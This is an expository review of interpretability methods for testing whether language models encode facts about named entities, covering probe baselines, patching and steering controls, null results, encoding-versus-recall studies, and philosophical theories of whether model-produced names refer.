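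These findings count more against claims that models conceal knowledge than against claims that they encode it. A margin that scores 0.89 is itself evidence that Qwen3 encodes something about which conclusions follow. The findings also cast doubt on any probe that predicts whether a model's own answer is right, like the one Tong and colleagues trained on questions about scientists, unless a text baseline is given the same answers. A text baseline would probably do worse on factual questions, because a wrong birthplace usually looks much like a right one.

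A misplaced threshold can't explain the probe's lead over the output scores in *Inside-Out*, because the measure depends only on how answers to the same question rank against each other. A bias towards certain answers, such as well-known companies, could still explain it. Villuri and colleagues didn't test facts about entities, and none of their models had more than 8 billion parameters. To apply their method to entities, an investigator would pair each true statement with a false one and compare the probe with the margin on the same pairs.

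### Testing whether the model uses the information

A probe can pass all of these checks even if the information it recovers never affects the model's output. Patching, steering and removal can show whether that information affects the output, if the investigator also checks what else the intervention changed.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built that second check into patching. Suppose a method has found a few directions in the hidden state that seem to encode a city's continent. The investigator runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the part of the state along those directions with the part from a sentence about Tokyo. If the directions encode the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". Making the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". One score, Cause, is the share of trials in which the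 targeted attribute changes as intended. Another, Iso, is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Replacing everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo would score about 0.5, because every attribute would change. Doing nothing would also score 0.5. A higher score requires directions that affect the continent more than the other attributes. A score of 1 may be impossible, since a city's country determines its continent and the model may not encode them separately.

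A patch to part of a state can also work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen, and a state with just two numbers is enough to illustrate it. Say that the first number is 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Eiffel Tower, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second number would make the model answer "Rome" if it were 1, but it is 0 for both landmarks. The investigator now patches from the Colosseum's state $c = (1, 0)$ into the Eiffel Tower's state $e = (-1, 0)$, along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

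$$e + \big[(c - e)\cdot v\big]\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patch created a signal that neither landmark produces, so this answer doesn't show where the model encodes the city.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in the MLPs of the largest GPT-2. Patching along them changed the city in the model's answer, but patching the MLP's entire internal state had almost no effect. The effect also disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that can't influence later layers. Both checks are worth running on any direction found by searching for an effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely in the hidden state between layers, which most entity probes use. The problem may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing hadn't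 located them.

The fair comparison for steering along a probe's weight vector is steering along a random vector of the same length at the same layer. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo along a probe's direction for social events in stories. At one strength, a random direction lowered the measure of such events by 6.6 percentage points. The probe's direction clearly had an effect, but its apparent size depends on the comparison. Relative to the random direction, steering along the probe's direction raised the measure by 23.7 points and steering against it lowered the measure by 17.8. Relative to the unsteered model, the rise was 17.1 points and the fall was 24.4.

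A single random direction is a weak control. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random dimensions of a model's states and discarded the rest. With as few as three, the model sometimes performed as well as before and sometimes far worse, depending on which three were kept. The control therefore needs several random directions. Ferrando and colleagues used ten in their refusal experiments. A stricter control would use directions derived from unrelated labels by the same method as the direction being tested. Tsatsos made 38 of these to judge whether further training had rotated his direction for harmful requests unusually far.

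If a model relies on a piece of information, removing it should make the model's output worse. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes information by training a linear probe, deleting the probe's direction from the hidden states, and repeating this with a new probe trained on what remains. Each deletion can also remove other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model's performance more than the repeated deletions did, so a drop in performance was poor evidence that the model had used the property. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, didn't have this problem. When the study explicitly gave the model the property that had been removed, performance also recovered better after these two methods than after the repeated deletions.

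Random labels make a poor control for experiments that remove information from a language model's representations. As *Amnesic Probing* points out, deleting the directions that separate randomly labelled words deletes the differences between the words themselves, which the model needs for almost everything it does.

### When a hidden state represents something

These checks are also relevant to a philosophical question, which is when a hidden state represents a property instead of merely correlating with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions and a test for each:

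- **Information.** The states carry information about the property. A probe should be able to recover it from inputs outside its training set.
- **Use.** The model uses that information for its task. Reducing it, while leaving other properties alone, should make the output worse in the expected way.
- **Possible error.** A state can be wrong about the property. Correcting it in such a case should improve the output.

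Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition, and expects experiments to satisfy them to varying degrees.

In the case of Miles Davis and the trumpet, the first condition requires a probe that recovers the instruments of musicians it wasn't trained on and beats the baselines above. For the second, an investigator would alter the state at his name until probes could no longer recover his instrument, while checking that probes for his nationality and birth year gave the same results as before. Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the model should then divide its probability among several instruments. If it produced "lead" or nonsense instead, the change would probably have damaged something else.

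The Volvo B58, which Gemma attributes to BMW, may be an example of the third condition. If the hidden state at "B58" encodes BMW as the maker, changing the encoded maker to Volvo should correct the answer. If the state encodes no maker, it doesn't misrepresent anything, and Gemma is supplying a maker that the state lacks.

Gemma may also have recalled BMW's engine of the same name. Correcting only the maker would then give an engine made by Volvo, and a proper correction would have to replace the engine with the bus. Replacing an entity should change many of its attributes at once, which is a problem for Harding's test because it requires other properties to stay roughly the same. One solution is to hold constant only what doesn't depend on the entity, such as the language of the prompt and the relation it asks about. If an investigator replaces France with Japan, for example, the model should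 give Japan's capital when asked for the capital, and likewise for its currency and language.

Harding defines representation relative to a task and sets aside whether a model's states are about the world. So even if a state at "Miles Davis" met all three conditions, we would still not know whether the name refers to the musician when the model writes it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to the first two but rejects the third. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a task, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why a system succeeds or fails. Even if that is right, the correction experiment is still a useful test of whether the model uses the representation, because many kinds of damage can spoil a right answer but few would turn a wrong answer into the right one.

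## Why a probe can miss what the model has

A null result needs checking just as a positive one does. Suppose an investigator tests a probe on 100 people, half of them musicians, and it labels 53 of the 100 correctly. The model may have stored nothing about who is a musician. But the probe may have read the wrong hidden state, or the test may have been too small to tell. The table lists seven ways a probe can miss information that the model has.

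| Cause | Typical sign | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong token or layer | The score changes a lot between neighbouring layers or tokens | Scan layers and tokens on some entities, then test the best choice on others |
| Information spread over several tokens | Short names succeed and equally famous long ones fail | Average or join the hidden states of all the name's tokens |
| Score accepts only one name or its first token | The wrong answers include aliases and partial answers | Rescore the same outputs with every alias, and read the remaining failures |
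| Form that the probe can't read | Patching the state changes the answer, but the probe finds nothing | Train a small neural network, with random labels as a control |
| Too few examples | The interval is wide, or the score still rises as training examples are added | Add entities, and try a property that the model certainly encodes on the same number |
| Fact retrieved only when asked for | The model answers the question, but a probe at the name finds nothing | Put the question in the prompt and read the state at its end |
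| Fact retrievable in one direction only | The name brings up the fact, but the fact doesn't bring up the name | Test both directions, and offer a choice of answers |

If the model lacks the information, the score should stay at its baseline in every retest. Each retest needs its own baseline, because looser scoring and more flexible probes leave more room for shortcuts. Running the retest on invented people shows how much of any improvement comes from the change of method alone.

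### Reading the wrong place

How much a probe recovers can depend on the layer. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained linear probes on every layer of BERT and the smallest version of GPT-2 to tell which of two demographic groups a sentence mentions, such as men or women. When only 30% of the sentences mentioned a group, the last layer was never the best, and switching to the best layer raised the AUROC by 0.009 to 0.060. In five of eight comparisons, the best layer was the first or second. Such early layers are probably not the best for facts about entities, because a word like "woman" is in the sentence from the start, whereas the model has to retrieve a birthplace, which seems to take until the middle layers. It still makes sense to test every layer in both cases.

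However, scanning many layers and tokens makes false positives more likely. An investigator who tries 32 layers at five tokens makes 160 comparisons, and with a 5% false-positive rate, about eight of them will look like successes even if the model encodes nothing. When Hai and Li ran their procedure on random numbers instead of hidden states, sets of 24 uncorrected tests produced at least one false positive 83 to 95% of the time. The retest therefore needs separate entities for choosing the layer and for the final score.

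Even the best single token may hold only part of the information. When a model answers a question about someone, its attention heads can read every token of the name, so the information doesn't all have to be in the last one. The Entity Lens recovered 65% of names from the last token's state, compared with 93% when it could also copy from the original text. A probe can use more of the information by reading the states of all the name's tokens. Joining four states of 4,096 numbers each gives the probe 16,384 weights to train, so it needs more training examples. Averaging the states adds no weights but can lose the order of the tokens.

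### Rejecting right answers

The scoring rule alone can produce a null result. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models questions from three English question-answering datasets and scored the same answers in two ways. A language model acting as judge accepted about 55% of the answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Exact matching accepted 38%, even allowing for the aliases listed in the datasets, because it rejects right answers that contain extra words.

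The judge was also too strict. One of the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts and found 14 errors, 13 of which were correct answers that the judge had rejected. Five of the rejected answers gave only the year of a date, and another gave 114,000 instead of 114,194.

The same problem affects decoders. Exact matching counted "Yangon" as a failure for Rangoon, and a score based on the token "Stevie" would miss a state that brings up "Wonder". Rescoring with a looser rule takes the least compute of the retests because it needs no new run of the model. The looser rule will also accept more lucky guesses, so the investigator should apply it to the control names too.

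### How many examples are enough?

The score of 53% on 100 people is compatible with a wide range of true accuracies. With an observed accuracy $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independent items, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.53 \pm 0.098$$

or about 43% to 63%. To see what 63% would mean, suppose that the model encodes the answer for a share $\alpha$ of the people, and that the probe reads those answers perfectly and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then $(1+\alpha)/2$. An accuracy of 53% corresponds to 6% of the people, and 63% corresponds to 26%. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that has nothing on any of these people from one that has a perfectly readable answer for a quarter of them.

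An interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}070$$

items. If the probe scored exactly 50% on that many, its true accuracy would probably be no higher than 53%.

The test can also miss a real signal. With 100 balanced items, a probe needs at least 59 correct answers to beat guessing at the 5% level. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% would fall short nearly four times in ten.

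These calculations assume that the items are independent, but questions about the same person usually aren't. Suppose that 1,070 items consist of ten questions about each of 107 people, and that the probe's correctness on any two questions about the same person has a correlation of 0.3. The items then give only as much precision as about 290 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 6 points either way. Adding questions about new people narrows the interval more than adding questions about the same people.

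Averaging over a mixed group can hide a strong signal even in a large test. Hai and Li derived a limit for this case, which is easy to follow when the signal is very clear wherever it exists. Pick one musician and one non-musician at random. If the model encodes the answer for at least one of them, and the probe gives people it has no information about a middling score, it ranks the two correctly. If the model encodes it for neither, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^2$, the ranking is a coin toss. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

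$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2$$

In Hai and Li's experiments, the probes scored 1.000 when every sentence mentioned a group. When only 30% did and the other sentences had random labels, the limit on a probe's score was 0.755, and the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73. If a model encodes the profession of only a tenth of the people in a test, the limit falls to 0.595. With 100 people, a score would have to reach about 0.63 to count as a detection under the test Hai and Li use for cross-validated scores, so the investigator would report a null result even if the model stored ten of the professions in a perfectly readable form. Splitting the people by fame and testing each subset separately can reveal such a signal, as long as each subset is large enough.

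### Would a stronger probe help?

A linear probe can miss information that the hidden states contain. In a simple example, each person's hidden state has two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the musicians are the people whose two numbers match. If all four combinations are equally common, each number is 1 for half of the musicians and half of everyone else, so neither number is informative by itself. Logistic regression would learn weights of zero and give everyone a probability of one half. A small neural network could learn to compare the two numbers and classify everyone correctly.

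Hai and Li tested whether more flexible probes do better in practice. They used six models, the largest of which was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The others were BERT and four sizes of GPT-2. They compared linear probes with small neural networks and with support vector machines, another kind of classifier that can draw curved boundaries, using 300 examples at a time. The 72 comparisons covered four kinds of demographic group and three proportions of informative sentences.

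| Probe | Median AUROC relative to linear | Gains over linear of more than 0.005 | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 of 72 |
| Small neural network | −0.015 | 4 of 72 | 53 of 72 |
| Support vector machine | −0.068 | 0 of 72 | 46 of 72 |

The largest gain was 0.035, and three of the four gains were on BERT. Switching to a stronger probe would have produced many more null results than it removed, most likely because a flexible probe needs more examples to learn the right boundary.

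The result on bias is weak evidence that facts are linearly readable. The demographic words were in the sentences, and a linear boundary separated them perfectly, so a nonlinear probe had almost nothing to add. It may have more to add for facts about entities, since linear relation maps missed nearly all of GPT-J's answers about companies' CEOs. The study's warning about sample size probably does apply to facts, and with more force, because an attribute with hundreds of possible values leaves few examples of each. If a small network beats the linear probe, the gap grows with more training entities, and random labels don't produce the same gain, a likely explanation for the original null result is that the information isn't linearly readable.

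### Facts that come up only when asked for

A model doesn't have to retrieve everything it has stored about Stevie Wonder each time it reads his name. It might retrieve his record label only when the text requires it, and a probe at the end of the name would then find nothing. Similarly, with the boxes, probes at the final token found little about any box except the one in question. A retest can add a question about the label and read the hidden state at the end of the question, just before the answer. The question itself narrows down the possible answers, so the baseline should use the same question about invented musicians.

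A question about a person can also fail to elicit a fact the model has learned. Small models trained on one biography per person could recite the text without associating most of the facts with the person's name. A model may recall such a fact only when the prompt resembles the text where it learned the fact.

The order of that text matters too. Berglund and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2024) that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is. For example, the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club" trains a model to predict the club from the band, but not the reverse, because the model learns to predict each word from the words before it. Unless other texts put the club first, the model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not who first played at the Boardwalk.

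Texts about people often give the name first and the facts afterwards. A model may therefore fail to recall an entity from a description that states an identifying fact, even if it easily recalls that fact when given the entity's name. An investigator who probes only with the description could wrongly conclude that the model hasn't stored the fact.

### Encoded but not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to give facts that they encode. It used only the models' answers, so it could include commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't read. Its 2,150 facts come from Wikipedia articles, and each links two entities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions in an automated process that included checks with web search.

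The test of whether a model encodes a fact gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. In one version the model had to continue the sentence, and in the other it had to answer a question. The test of whether the model knows the fact consisted of four questions, asked without the article. Two direct questions asked for the entity that comes later in the article, and two reversed questions asked for the one that comes first.

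Each model answered every question eight times. Let $g(q)$ be the share of right answers to question $q$, leaving out the few that the grader couldn't classify as right or wrong. If $\mathcal{E}_f$ is the pair of tests with context for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the four questions without it, then

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

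A fact counts as encoded after one success, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. Calderon and colleagues measured knowledge both with and without letting the model write out intermediate reasoning ("thinking") before it answers. They measured encoding only without thinking, since a model might reason its way to an answer that it hasn't stored.

The strongest of 13 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11 to 12% with thinking. In the open Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to encode 85% of the facts and the 27-billion-parameter model failed to encode 23%. Greater size mainly reduced the number of facts that models failed to encode, and a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts that they had encoded.

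The gap between encoding and knowledge depends partly on the definitions, because encoding requires one success in two tests and knowledge requires four in four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test, with or without the article, would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, despite having no special difficulty in recalling anything. Real answers to related questions aren't independent, so the effect is smaller than that, but it must account for some of the reported gap. The article's text might also help a strong model infer an answer. It can't reveal most answers, though, because the smallest Gemma was given the same text and failed on 85% of the facts.

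Comparisons that apply the same standard to both sides avoid the problem with the definitions. The table shows the percentage of encoded facts that a model recalled. The last column adds the reported gains from thinking to the scores without it.

| Model and type of question | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, most viewed fifth of pages | 84.6 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, least viewed fifth of pages | 63.3 | 83.4 |
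| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9 | about 95 |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74 | about 93 |

Gemini encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most viewed, so obscurity affected recall far more than encoding. A null result for a minor politician is therefore weaker evidence that a strong model encodes no facts about him than earlier work on small models would suggest.

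Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, the disadvantage disappeared, and for nine models the reversed questions were easier. They conclude that models learn the connection in both directions and have trouble only with recall. The result doesn't quite establish that models learn both directions. If "Oasis" is among the options, a model can go from the band to the club, the direction in which it learned the fact, and check whether the club matches the question. A choice of answers is still a good retest, because it separates a fact that the model has stored but can't recall from one it hasn't stored.

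Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. In models trained to reason before answering, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts they didn't encode. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model find stored facts, since each question concerns a single fact and needs no chain of deductions. They also checked whether thinking merely produces more varied guesses, and found that it made answers to the same question more consistently right. For reversed questions, a model could also be listing likely bands and checking each one in the direction it learned, but they didn't test this.

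Probe results are hard to interpret when the model is retested with thinking. Once the model has written "Oasis" in its reasoning, later hidden states can encode the name simply because it's in the text. A right answer after thinking is evidence that the model has the fact somewhere, but it doesn't show that the hidden state at the original name or description encoded it.

### Supplying the first token

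Sok and colleagues looked for the point at which recall fails. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and started its answer with the first token of the correct one, a method they call first-token cueing. If the answer was Paris, for example, the model might get "P" and have to continue. They left out questions with single-token answers, because the cue would have been the whole answer.

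The single-token cue corrected 22 to 49% of the errors, depending on the model. In all but the three weakest models, the share was 40 to 49%, and it was about the same for Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The cue also made some right answers wrong, but in every model it corrected more than three times as many answers as it spoiled. A random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models. In Llama, a plausible but wrong token also lowered accuracy, while a neutral opening that announced an answer made little difference.

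None of these controls rules out a good guess. A model that has never stored which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might still answer "Paris" when told that it begins with "P". Sok and colleagues therefore ran a crossed-cue control:

1. They selected questions for which the right first token wasn't among the model's own likely candidates.
2. They paired questions that ask for the same type of answer, such as two questions about places.
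3. They gave each question its own first token in one run and its partner's in another. The partner's token couldn't begin a right answer.
4. They compared how confidently the model continued after each token, using the average uncertainty of its word choices.

The main comparison includes only questions for which the model gave the two tokens similar probabilities before the cue. If the cue only narrowed down the guesses, the model should be about equally confident after either token. The last column of the table shows how often it was more confident after the right token, where chance is 50%.

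| Model | Errors that the right first token corrected | More confident after the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 46.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 43.5% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 43.3% | 60.0% |

The preference is real but modest. The model would score 66.7% if it recognised the right start for a third of the questions and chose at random for the rest. Recognition might also rest on something less than the fact, such as a loose association between the question and a country. The smaller Llama's preference held up under a finer sorting of answer types, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The control supports the claim that some of the corrected errors involve stored facts, but it doesn't show which ones.

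As further evidence, Sok and colleagues had the two Llama models reason through each question 16 times, without a cue. For the smaller model, at least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the larger model, the figures were 62% and 47%. Sok and colleagues treat a single success in 16 attempts as a sign that the model encodes the fact, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding excludes thinking and requires more than half of the answers to be right. One success in 16 is a much weaker standard, which a lucky guess can meet.

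These findings matter for measures based on a name's first token, such as the entity recall score, because these models most often went wrong at the start of the name. A low score could mean that the model lacks the entity, or that it ranks a wrong start above the right one for a name it could otherwise complete. Cueing can help to separate the two, but only if the investigator knows the answer and also tries a wrong cue for comparison. When Sok and colleagues had the smaller Llama try 36 possible first characters and choose by its own confidence, this helped little, because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong start.

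### What a null result licenses

A null result shows only that this probe couldn't recover the information from the place tested with the amount of data used. For the 100 people, a careful researcher would report that a linear probe at a particular token and layer didn't detect which of them are musicians, and that its true accuracy could be as high as 63%. The researcher wouldn't conclude that the model has no information about who they are.

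The case that a model lacks a fact gets stronger as more tests that should have found it fail. The most useful check is a positive control. If the same kind of probe, with the same number of examples, easily recovers whether a name belongs to a person or a place, the procedure works for at least one property. Researchers can then test for the fact without a probe by asking direct and reversed questions, offering a choice of answers, prompting the model with passages from likely training texts, and letting it think before answering. If the results for real people are no better than for invented ones in any of these tests, the most plausible explanation is that the model lacks the fact, though a single well-controlled success would overturn that conclusion.

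A null result is also specific to the model probed. A null result from a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters may be correct, since that model failed to encode most of the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, but it would be a poor guide to GPT-5, which encoded nearly all of them.

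## Whether a model can refer without identifying facts

Suppose a model writes that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano taught in Bologna (he taught in Turin), and no test, however often repeated, finds a fact in the model that is true of Peano alone. This result is unlikely for a frontier model and someone so well known, but it could easily be correct for a small model or an obscure person. The sentence might be false about Peano, or it might not be about anyone. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, use this example to show why the difference matters. If the name refers to nobody, the sentence is neither true nor false until a reader interprets it, so an investigator could check it only against readers' interpretations, not against Peano's life.

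Reference can belong to a word or to the person who uses it. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, two people see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. When one of them says Jones is raking the leaves, the word "Jones" refers to Jones, but the speaker is in a sense referring to Smith. Speaker reference depends on whom the speaker has in mind, so a model would need something like intentions to achieve it. Word reference may require less, and most philosophers who argue that language models can refer claim this only for the words the models produce.

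### The description theory and the cases against it

On the description theory, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers by way of what speakers know about its bearer. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, states it in the general form that Kripke gave it. For every name there is a description that competent users associate with it, and the name refers to the one entity that fits this description, or fits it best. John Searle allowed the description to be a bundle of facts, not all of which have to fit. If some facts count for more than others, the bundle version amounts to

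$$\mathrm{ref}(N) = \arg\max_{x} \sum_i w_i F_i(x)$$

where $F_i(x)$ is 1 if entity $x$ has property $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that property. A model that encodes only that Peano was a mathematician would give every mathematician the same score. Nobody would fit best, so on this theory the model's "Peano" wouldn't refer to anyone. Koch adds that having more facts might not be enough. A model trained only on text has no obvious way to tell which facts belong to the description that fixes the reference of "Barack Obama" and which are merely true of him.

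In the 1970s, Kripke, Keith Donnellan and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers to give up the theory. They described speakers who seem to refer even though the theory implies that they don't, in some cases because they know too little. Kripke imagined somebody who has picked up the name "Richard Feynman" and knows only that he was a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann. This person can still refer to Feynman. Putnam made a similar point about the many people who know of no difference between elms and beeches. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false. It would be true if "beech" stood for whatever fits the little that this person knows about beeches.

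Speakers can also refer to someone about whom they have false beliefs. Many people know Thales only as the Greek philosopher who held that everything is water. Donnellan imagined that the man ancient writers called Thales never held this view, but an unknown hermit did. The name would still refer to the man the writers were discussing, not to the hermit. Koch's own example combines ignorance with error. Martha has lived cut off from the news and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that he was not born in the United States. This is her only belief about Obama, and it is false of him but true of billions of other people. Yet when she asks whether he is still alive, she is asking about Obama.

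The causal-historical theory explains these cases by saying that someone fixes a name's reference, usually in the presence of the bearer and sometimes with a description, and other people then pick the name up and pass it on. Kripke added that anyone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from, and this condition causes most of the trouble for language models. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you start a new chain of use instead of joining the old one.

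### Luke's Peano and a model's

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply Kripke's reasoning to a logic student named Luke. Luke first hears of Peano in a one-sentence article, which states that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The article is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke then texts the claim to a friend.

Luke's one substantive belief about Peano states an identifying fact, but about Gödel. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fits that belief, it would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message seems to be about Peano, and plainly false. Luke's reference doesn't depend on a more modest belief either, such as that people in Peano's day called him "Peano". If, as Mandelkern and Linzen imagine, both men's contemporaries had called them "Georg Kreisel" and the present names came later, that belief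 would be false too, but Luke would still be referring to Peano.

A language model could take Luke's place if its training text contained many copies of his article and nothing else about Peano. An investigator trains a probe on other mathematicians to recover what each proved, then applies it to the model's hidden state at the end of "Peano". The probe outputs "proved incompleteness". If this result passes every check, including the test of whether the model uses the information, then the model encodes and uses an identifying fact that is true of someone other than Peano.

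A benchmark would count the model's sentence "Peano proved incompleteness" as an error, since Peano didn't prove it. On the description theory, however, the sentence could be a true statement about Gödel under an unusual name. Calling it false assumes that "Peano" refers to Peano regardless of what the model encodes about him. Any test that counts false statements about named people makes the same assumption when the model itself writes the name.

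Something similar may happen in real models. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, Rohweder and colleagues found a top-scoring token that fitted a law firm named Thommessen. On the description theory, a model that encoded only the firm's attributes at the actor's name would be using his name to refer to the firm. On the causal-historical theory, what the name refers to depends on whether this use continues the history of the actor's name or the firm's, and the training text probably contains both.

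When a human speaker uses a name that has several bearers, the natural way to tell which one it stands for is to ask whom they meant. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that other evidence can replace the speaker's intention. Their example is "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where the kiwi could be a fruit or a bird. The surrounding text usually shows which is meant, and so can the model's hidden states, which form separate groups for the different senses of a word. Tests of whether a model keeps two entities apart can therefore help show which bearer a name stands for, even if identifying facts have no role in reference.

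### How a model's words could get their reference

A common argument against reference in language models is that a model trained on text receives only strings of symbols, and the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings have histories. People wrote "Peano" because of earlier uses that lead back to the man, and the text has this history whether or not a model can discover it. Luke can't discover it either, and he believes that the earlier uses lead back to whoever proved incompleteness. By contrast, if ants happen to crawl into the shape of his sentence, the pattern has no such history and refers to nobody.

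The remaining question is whether a model continues the history as Luke does or only produces similar shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They count the ordinary way in which chatbots converse as evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument. They consider several conditions that membership might impose:

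- Speakers may have to draw some of the usual inferences, for instance from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen see no obstacle here, because models learn connections between words.
- Speakers may have to intend the name for whoever fits their substantive beliefs. Luke's case rules this out.
- Speakers may have to think explicitly about their community and its use of the name. That would exclude young children, who clearly use names to refer.
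- Speakers may need an implicit intention to use the name as their community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have one.

They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He gradually learns to write, and most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The case is a good reply to the argument from isolation, but it doesn't answer the objection about intentions, because Izzy evidently has intentions when he writes a message demanding to be let out.

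Koch tries to explain how models could refer without intentions, assuming for the sake of argument that they have no mental states. He argues that the purpose of Kripke's condition is to exclude cases like the aardvark, in which a speaker breaks with earlier use. People mostly use a name automatically once they have learned it, so later uses require only that the speaker doesn't intend to depart from earlier ones. A system without intentions meets this requirement trivially. Learning the name requires more, because something has to connect the learner's future uses with other people's past ones. In people this is usually an intention, but Koch argues that in models it is training, which builds them to apply words as they are used in the training text.

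A user can still tell a chatbot to call an aardvark "Napoleon", and it will probably comply. This doesn't obviously undermine Koch's argument, since the user has started a new chain of reference and the model has joined it.

Philosophers also disagree about which stage of training matters for reference. Koch points to the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token. According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that reference requires a standard of correctness aimed at truth, and that models get this standard mainly from later training on human feedback. If this view is right, the words produced by GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which were not trained on human feedback, may not refer at all. Much of the research on factual recall used these models.

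### Where the information came from

Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt gave information a larger role than Kripke did, without returning to the description theory. Evans was concerned with names that change their reference without anyone intending it, such as "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland but came to name the island through a misunderstanding. On his view, a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it, even if that information fits something else better. Koch adapts this to models by treating the statistics a model stores about the words around a name as the information it associates with that name. These statistics came from people's writing, so the name refers to the main source of what those people believed.

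The idea of a mental file gives a similar result. A mental file is like a folder in which someone collects information about one thing. Many philosophers who use the idea hold that the connection through which the information arrives determines what the file is about, so a file full of errors can still be a file on Peano. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply this framework to names in AI systems in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Their general method, which Koch borrows, is to take a theory of human reference and remove whatever is peculiar to humans, leaving a pattern that other systems could share.

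The closest known counterparts of files in language models are probably the binding identifiers that distinguish Alice from Bob and the hidden states that group mentions of the same entity. If a model has files, failing to find identifying facts about Peano would show only that its file on him is nearly empty. A single file for both Peano and Gödel would be a more serious problem for reference, because the file might have no dominant source of information.

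These theories also make Luke's case less clear. If the article's writer had confused the two men, Luke's only information about "Peano" would come from Gödel's work, and on Evans's view the name might refer to Gödel. To check this for a model, an investigator would have to trace the information back through the training text. A probe can't do this because it only recovers what the model encodes.

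### Can training replace an intention?

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history doesn't in general settle what the word refers to. He uses Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. The history of our word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because H₂O was there when people came to use the word and XYZ wasn't. But that history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every sample of H₂O contains oxygen, so oxygen was there too.

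Ostertag doubts that deference to chemists could settle what "water" refers to, because chemists use the word in more than one way. Any ordinary water will do for a warm bath that keeps a reaction at a steady temperature, but an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes requires a more specific kind. A similar problem arises for people's names. When Peano's parents named him, both the child and his face were present, so something besides the causal chain has to explain why "Peano" doesn't name his face.

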